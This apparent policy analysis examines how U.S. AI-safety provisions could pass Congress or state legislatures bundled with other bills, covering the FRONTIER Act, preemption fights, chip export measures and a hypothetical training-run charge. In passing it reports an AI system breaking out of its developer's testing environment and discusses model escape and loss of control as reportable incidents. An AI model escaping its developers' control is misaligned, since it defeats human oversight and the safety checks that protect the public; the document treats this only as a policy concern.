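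The EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner. A spokesperson told Axios that "not monetizing" the health effects did not mean ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The agency promised to resume monetizing them once its models met "rigorous" standards.

Estimates of these benefits are uncertain. For the 2011 mercury rule, the EPA's 95 percent confidence range for total benefits was $3.2 billion to $110 billion using one study and $8 billion to $260 billion using the other. Both ranges started below the rule's cost. But the EPA published them, which is one way to avoid false precision. Leaving the benefit out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, and zero was outside both ranges. Costs are uncertain too, and the forecast for the mercury rule was too high.

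Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, called the idea of not considering public health benefits "anathema to the very mission of EPA", according to Gizmodo's *EPA will no longer factor health costs into rules*. The agency can still describe those benefits in words, but if it gives costs in dollars and deaths only in words, it can more easily justify weakening a rule and will find it harder to justify tightening one.

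On 12 February the EPA also repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the conclusion that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. With it, the agency repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had the finding as their legal basis. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles "for the purpose of addressing global climate change concerns". The definitions of greenhouse gases that Congress added to the Act in 2022 did not prevent the repeal.

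Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and a coalition led by four state attorneys general followed in March. The EPA has to overcome the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases from new vehicles. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) argues that the ruling stands in the agency's way and calls its attempts to get around it "wholly unpersuasive", even though the article's author had drafted a brief supporting the EPA's reading of the Act.

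The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines only for preliminary motions. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) reports that by mid-August the judges had still not scheduled written arguments on the main question. Both writers support the repeal and suspect the court of delaying until a new President can reverse the repeal.

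The January and February changes both weaken climate rules. In the repeal, the EPA says it has no authority to regulate vehicles to protect the climate. Under the new accounting, it no longer puts a dollar value on a carbon rule's main health benefit, the reduction in particles and ozone. If the challengers win in court, the EPA will regain a legal basis for vehicle standards, but it could still leave out the value of that reduction when it decides how strict to make the standards.

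A rule that is justified only if officials count a second benefit is vulnerable, because they can stop counting it without asking Congress. The mercury rule was vulnerable in this way, and an AI audit requirement defended by its near-term security benefits could be too. The 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide has been safer. Nearly all its benefits also come from reducing fine particles, but Congress set the cap by statute, so the EPA does not have to show that it is worth its cost to keep it in force.

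## What has happened when AI provisions were packaged in Congress and the states?

The best-known attempt to pass an AI measure inside a larger federal bill would have limited regulation. In 2025, Republicans tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws in the same reconciliation bill that cut the clean-energy credits.

### The ban on state AI laws

The House passed the bill, including the ten-year ban, in May 2025. A ban on state laws has little effect on the federal budget, so it was likely to fail the Byrd rule in the Senate. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

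Cruz still needed votes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child-safety laws, then abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he was going to lose. But the ban was easy to oppose because senators could vote against it without voting against the tax cuts in the rest of the bill, a choice that supporters of tobacco regulation did not have in 2004.

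House Republican leaders next looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, which partly revived the condition that the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

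The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rested on the group's own assumptions. Even if correct, the figure would not make a plain ban on state AI laws easy to pass through reconciliation, because opponents could call the revenue a by-product of changing state law.

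### Preemption in exchange for child safety

In 2026 the White House and Senate Republicans offered to combine preemption with federal laws on child safety and deepfakes. In its framework of 20 March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed the framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

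The offer had little appeal for groups that cared about children, because many states already had child-safety laws. Supporters of new federal protections could also pursue them without accepting preemption. In January the Senate passed a separate bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, though the House had not taken it up by mid-November. Senators also put a child-exploitation measure in their amendments to the defence bill. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

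The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that existing federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the Commission had no authority to do this. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on the suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI when the state made the change. The lawsuits may have influenced Colorado's legislators, but they don't show that an executive order or an agency statement can override a state law.

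### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that combined federal safety duties with preemption of state laws. Its 269 pages set rules for frontier developers and also covered research funding, teacher training, workforce programmes and cybersecurity. It would also have extended to 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That law's long-term renewal had stalled for unrelated reasons.

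The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. States could still have regulated how people use AI. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act. Trahan's office also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although under the text this was the same as preemption.

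Several safety groups opposed the package even though it contained duties they wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think its duties were strong enough to justify preemption. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected to the three-year freeze. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

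The draft's breadth also caused a procedural problem because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its drafters split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

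The catastrophic-risk provisions became a separate bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Splitting the draft let the research and education measures advance without waiting for agreement on safety and preemption. But it removed any guarantee that the safety provisions would advance with them. If leaders reassembled only the bills that committees had approved, the package could pass without its most contested part.

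### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The table, based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), shows the bill's three tiers. Companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

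| Tier | Additional size test, over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit of compliance each year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
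| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay a licensed outside verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The June draft had instead defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on development but earned only $200 million would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the June draft. The difference matters because a company can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

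The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

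Companies would have to report some events that fall well below those thresholds. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said it would bring to light incidents like one that week, in which an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Companies could have to report such an escape even if nobody was hurt.

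The verifiers of the largest companies would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The EPA's mercury rule raised a similar problem, because the result depended on which benefits officials counted. A developer would have reason to estimate a model's commercial value generously when much of the risk falls on others. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would still make the initial decision to release a risky model.

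A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days. Together, the two orders could restrict a model for about four and a half months before the government had to make a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order could be $10 million a day for each violation, ten times the maximum for violating the Act's reporting and audit duties.

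The Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from conflicting orders, but if the Secretary declined to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

### From preemption to a federal floor

Section 9(b) of the July bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

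The narrower scope won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. It later called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, though he thought it would be difficult to pass.

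In exchange for the narrower scope, the sponsors had made preemption permanent, with no expiry date in section 9(b). Preemption would also take effect before the federal system was ready. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and ARI expected a market for their services to take years to develop. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Their worry about delay was reasonable, given that the calorie-label rule took eight years to come into force.

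ARI also noticed that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors had built the FRONTIER Act from the draft's commerce-related parts, so the protections may have dropped out because of how they divided the package between committees.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared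 to go ahead without him.

A federal floor removes the safety groups' main objection, but it gives developers much less than full preemption would. A company that already complies with California's law gains little when Congress overrides weaker laws elsewhere. Schruers said at a panel on 1 December that preemption was not an objective in itself and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach. A floor would not guarantee that consistency, because states could still add different requirements above it.

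Courts might also struggle to say which law is more protective when one sets a shorter deadline and the other covers more companies. For example, federal law might require every frontier developer to report an incident within 72 hours, while a state law requires only the largest developers to report, within 24 hours. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time, but developers would then face a mixture of federal and state requirements.

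Trahan's revision resembles what senators did to the 1998 tobacco bill when they removed the companies' legal protection. Her position is stronger in one respect, because several large AI developers support transparency and audits for their own reasons. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates backed those measures. But she will need some Republican votes in the Senate unless Democrats change the filibuster, and the Republican who wrote the bill with her has not endorsed the new version.

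### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The AI measures closest to getting into the final version concern exports of computer chips rather than the safety of AI models.

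On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills. Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that House and Senate leaders had already given their approval and that Scott's was the last the sponsors needed. Negotiators expected to publish the final text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

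| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Further restrict sales to China of machines for making chips |

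A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had failed a year earlier. It would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defence bill. The technology industry's preemption proposal was also left out, so the must-pass deadline was not enough to get either measure enacted.

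The chip bills gained support in November 2026, when the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The sponsors already had drafts that they had worked on for months. They also made concessions. A version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Lau and colleagues describe would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act by letting companies apply for permission to service restricted machines, rather than banning this.

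The child-exploitation measure comes from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse, and would penalise some platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that the measure was in a manager's amendment, a set of changes that a bill's managers offer together. This meant the measure was in the Senate's negotiating text but might not be in the final law.

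None of these measures would require an American developer to audit a frontier model or report a loss of control. The chip bills might slow the development of dangerous models in China, but their supporters mainly present them as protection against a rival country. The defence bill may therefore become a large AI package without a catastrophic-risk provision like those in the FRONTIER Act.

### Data-centre costs in a permitting law

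A smaller AI measure had already become law as part of a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which Trump signed on 3 December. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reported that the law requires new data centres to have plans to pay for any electricity demand they add or to build their own power sources.

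A separate bill on data-centre costs had done worse. It passed the House by 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57 to 43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would have directed state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they needed. The permitting law goes further, so some Democrats may have wanted a stronger measure rather than a larger package.

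The permitting law gave technology companies and builders faster approvals and shorter deadlines for lawsuits, and it gave consumers some protection from higher electricity bills. But it also weakened environmental review, a change that Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called a major rollback. The bargain addressed a cost that voters could already see on their bills, unlike the harms that frontier-safety rules are meant to prevent.

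### Prospects after the elections

Voters strengthened the case for AI legislation in November. In one exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two issues, so the result does not show how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk rather than electricity prices.

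Democrats will have at least 259 House seats from January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any AI bill that has not become law by then. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties. Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, which could make it easier to write a broad package without dividing it among eight committees. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.

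Lawmakers have also proposed narrower bills, such as the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would let the government intervene earlier than it could under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, but only if the agency had enough staff to finish reviews on time.

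### Why Utah's package failed

Utah's HB 286 combined catastrophic-risk duties with child protection. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, wrote the bill, which covered developers that trained models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, as well as a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The bill would also have required companies to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

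A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026) says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it.

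The bill failed even with the child-protection plan in it, although Trump had said in his executive order that his proposed federal law should leave state child-safety rules alone. A White House that objected to the frontier duties could oppose the whole bill and still support protecting children by other means.

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier-safety laws as standalone bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill. That same autumn, California passed a different law to regulate chatbots that befriend children. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois passed its bill in 2026.

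Party control explains the difference between Utah and the other three states at least as well as the form of the bill does, so these results do not show that separate bills work better. Democrats controlled those three states and had less reason to follow a Republican White House. Connecticut, also under Democratic control, enacted a broad AI package in 2026 even though CCIA asked the governor to veto it.

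After opposing the White House, Fiefia still defeated a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring his bill back in 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden most of the catastrophic-risk duties in his package but left its child-protection plan in place. Trahan's revision would let Utah keep any of those duties that are stronger than the federal ones.

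## Which AI risk provisions would fit which kind of package?

After the White House attacked Utah's HB 286, the state's leaders separated its two subjects, child safety and frontier safety. House Speaker Mike Schultz said his chamber would "for sure" go ahead with a bill on companion chatbots but would keep studying the one that added frontier-safety duties (Route Fifty, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). Doug Fiefia had argued for HB 286 on the floor with the story of a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The House majority leader set the bill aside without a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The theme of child safety did not keep both subjects in one bill, because leaders could protect children without the frontier duties.

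### Six provisions and four vehicles

How well a provision fits a package depends on whether the provision spends or raises money, puts a duty on companies, or lets an official stop a company's work. The table rates how well six provisions fit four kinds of package. These ratings are untested inferences from the earlier cases and the texts of current bills.

| Provision | Budget bill (reconciliation) | Year-end or defence bill | Child-safety package | Stand-alone frontier bill |
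|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for government model testing | Good: it is federal spending | Good: annual spending bills already fund the Commerce Department | Fair: could pay for tests of chatbots that children use | Fair: can authorize a programme, but Congress usually funds it separately |
| Incident reporting | Poor, unless the government needs the report to collect a charge | Fair: costs little and has a security purpose | Fair: suits harm to minors better than loss of control | Good: uses the same definitions and regulator |
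| Independent audits | Poor, except perhaps as a condition for a discount | Fair for models the military buys, poor for others | Fair: one auditor could check for both kinds of harm | Good: can include a licensing system for auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Poor: little effect on the budget | Fair: short and cheap | Fair: the same employees may know about both kinds of harm | Good: helps regulators find violations |
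| Emergency power to suspend a model | Poor: regulates rather than raising money | Poor: one negotiator's objection could remove it | Poor: reaches far beyond children | Good fit, but hard to pass |
| Charge on very large training runs | Good: raises money | Poor: belongs to the tax committees | Poor: little connection to children | Fair: could pay for oversight, but adds a fight over taxes |

Funding for testing fits more kinds of package than any other provision, and a stand-alone bill may need one of those packages to provide it. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of regulations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no funding for the work. But more money would not settle every doubt about government testing. The department's testing centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute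 and has changed its name twice. WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects lawmakers to ask how recent leadership and staffing changes have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

The defence bill is a good fit for rules on the government's own use of AI, such as the limits on military AI that the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends. Duties on private developers are harder to include. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and neither committee writes the defence bill. Defence negotiators would therefore want agreement from the leaders of those committees, who have their own plans for AI legislation.

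Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Sponsors could propose these two provisions separately. The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability resembles an ordinary security standard, so it might get into a defence bill more easily than the power to order a shutdown.

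A child-safety package has popular support but no deadline. The House passed one in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure. In August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own, including protections against AI chatbots, and several senators called the House version "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). On 30 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the main Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by unanimous consent. In November 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass it (Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*).

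That bill lets states adopt stronger protections. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state frontier-safety laws, so a package containing both would have treated state law in opposite ways. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and would be easier to combine with that bill.

### A training-run charge under the budget rules

Suppose Congress charged AI developers $20 million for every 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run beyond the first 10<sup>26</sup>. A company that used 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would owe $100 million. Fifteen such runs a year would bring in $1.5 billion, or $15 billion over ten years.

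The charge would change federal revenue, so it would pass the first Byrd test. Its supporters would also have a good case that the revenue was not "merely incidental". As with the methane charge of 2022, few companies would owe it, and they could continue their activities if they paid.

Sponsors might want to attach other provisions to the charge. The Congressional Research Service suggests checking such provisions by imagining the words deleted and seeing whether the budget estimate would change. The Congressional Budget Office does not always need to give an exact figure, as long as it can confirm a budgetary effect.

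| Provision attached to the charge | Effect of deleting it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report the operations they used | The government could not calculate what they owe | Survives |
| The government can inspect computing records | Companies could understate their use and pay less | Probably survives |
| Companies that pass a safety audit pay half | Revenue would rise | Uncertain |
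| Companies must report a model's escape | No change in revenue | Removed |
| An official can suspend a dangerous model | Little or no change in revenue | Removed |

The audit discount would give companies a strong incentive to be audited, since a company that owed $100 million could save $50 million by passing an audit that cost, say, $5 million. Opponents would argue that Congress had designed the discount to force companies into audits and that its effect on revenue was incidental. Supporters could point to the methane charge, which exempted companies that complied with certain EPA regulations. The parliamentarian could reasonably agree with either side.

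The suspension power would probably fail even with heavy fines for disobeying an order. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $10 million a day would raise money only if a company defied the government, and most companies would obey. Suspending a training run might also reduce revenue from the charge, but only as a side effect of stopping a dangerous model.

Committee jurisdiction would be another obstacle. The Senate Finance Committee could write the charge as a tax, but the Commerce Committee could contribute provisions within its own jurisdiction only if the budget resolution gave it separate instructions.

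A charge that passed these tests would probably do little to slow AI development. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also reduces its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money is unlikely to slow AI much. If Congress raised the rate in the example a hundredfold, the company would owe $10 billion and might cancel the run, in which case the government would collect nothing. The high rate would also be harder to defend as budget policy because it would look more like a ban. The safety benefit of a lower charge would come mainly from the records it produced and any testing it paid for.

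Critics oppose any tax on computing power meant to slow AI. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation, and that Congress should help workers adapt instead. This argument is stronger against a tax meant to protect jobs than against a small charge meant to fund safety testing.

Tax proposals already before Congress would not supply the same records, because the government could collect the money without knowing which models a company had trained. The economists Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of computing equipment and taxing its use, according to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A training-run charge would tax use. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, has instead proposed an excise tax on data centres based on total revenue or sales, according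 to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Senator Mark Warner wants to stop companies that control AI data centres from deducting equipment costs faster than the normal schedule. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's proposal would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

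Warner's wider framework also includes the first federal requirement for developers to give the government access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Congress could enact his tax change through reconciliation but probably not the access requirement, so using that route would split his package.

The President could also veto a budget bill, even one passed through reconciliation. If every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the new Democratic majorities fall well short of both.

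President Trump's 2027 budget requests $350 billion in defence spending through reconciliation, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If the outgoing Republican Congress does not provide it, Democrats could offer part of the money in return for Trump's signature on an AI charge, though many of them would dislike that trade.

### The case for joining AI safety to other causes

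Some child-safety advocates already want rules that would reach beyond children. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, lobbied for a California bill whose original version would have required AI developers to have their products audited for safety. Danny Weiss, the group's chief advocacy officer, compared this to testing a car seat before parents can buy it. He suggested in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that broader testing for harmful behaviour would benefit others as well as child users.

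One audit system could serve both purposes, but it would need separate tests for each. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The benefit of a combined system would come from sharing a regulator, access rights and rules on auditors' independence.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about a patchwork of laws for different risks. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements for frontier companies, with risks to children as one part of the system. Child safety would then depend on the frontier rules, so it would be harder for legislators to keep one and drop the other.

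In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht argues that narrow child-safety laws could use up the public pressure for wider regulation. He expects age checks to fail because children will lie about their age or move to less careful services. Companies might still support the checks, since they could blame a child or parent for getting around them. Each narrow law would also make AI's influence on adults less prominent in politics. Leicht would rather use the attention to create licensed private regulators, which resemble the FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers. However, he recommends them mainly for near-term harms and is less sure about long-term risks.

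The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed passing child-safety standards first. He told Canadian legislators that child safety was "so incredibly politically salient and winnable", according to openparliament.ca. He argued that once governments accepted that AI companies had to meet safety standards, they could add more, such as preventing models from teaching terrorists to make bioweapons. This sequence avoids asking child-safety groups to risk their bill for someone else's cause, but it relies on Congress returning to the subject.

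People concerned about data centres or jobs are other possible allies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the roughly 300 people at the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support. In November 2026, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But people who want to stop a local building project may lose interest in AI policy once they succeed.

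Bills about jobs mostly propose taxes and spending. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and help create jobs for displaced workers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Such a bill could also pay for government testing of AI models, but sponsors would find it harder to justify including audits or incident reports.

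Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* warned that technology companies and their lobbyists had overtaken supporters of regulation. It urged people worried about present harms to work with those worried about long-term ones.

### The case for keeping them apart

Many potential allies distrust one another. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* repeats the criticism that people who warn of human extinction are distracting the public from their own financial interest in the spread of AI. It contrasts them with advocates who focus on AI's current harms, including its effects on workers. Those advocates may see a joint bill as a way for the extinction campaign to benefit from the popularity of their issues.

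Dean Ball, who is more sceptical of regulation, makes a similar complaint. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* that some people fighting a broader war against AI treat child safety as a "useful entry point". He also thinks they exploit public confusion over how much harm chatbots do to children. If sponsors use weak claims about children to argue for audits of frontier models, critics who disprove those claims will also damage the case for the audits.

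Combining issues in one bill also gives each group more to lose. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft Great American AI Act would sacrifice current and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had concerns about the draft but called the narrower FRONTIER Act the "strongest" AI safety proposal so far (Capitol Releases). She praised its auditing provisions and its narrower override of state laws, so her preference does not show that she objected to the draft's breadth.

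Even Fiefia now says states should handle children's online safety and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith reports that he took this position at a panel in December 2026. He still plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah, which makes sense if he doubts that Congress will act. He said he was not confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

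Salib (2025), writing in Lawfare, was puzzled that people who fear AI catastrophes often oppose bills meant to prevent them. His argument supports accepting a targeted bill when Congress offers one rather than waiting for a better or broader law. Legislators can also examine such a bill openly and know what they are voting for.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also drafted a separate bill to have ready for a crisis. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* defends this approach and warns that an "end-run" around legislators who refuse will backfire. The approach had an early test in 2026, when representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. By mid-November, the bill had only 11 cosponsors and remained in committee. A crisis and a finished draft were not enough to pass a law in those four months, though they may have helped the bill attract sponsors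 from both parties.

### Few companies and a moving target

The 1990 acid-rain programme eventually covered almost every fossil-fuel power plant, so most states had owners, workers and customers whose members of Congress could bargain for them. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would cover only the largest developers. With so few companies, regulators could watch each one closely and sponsors could negotiate with all of them. But sponsors would have fewer local interests to win over with side payments, and losing one company's support would matter more. AI also has no large industry like the manufacturers of new refrigerants, who expected in 2020 to profit from stricter rules. Auditing might become such an industry once a law creates demand for it.

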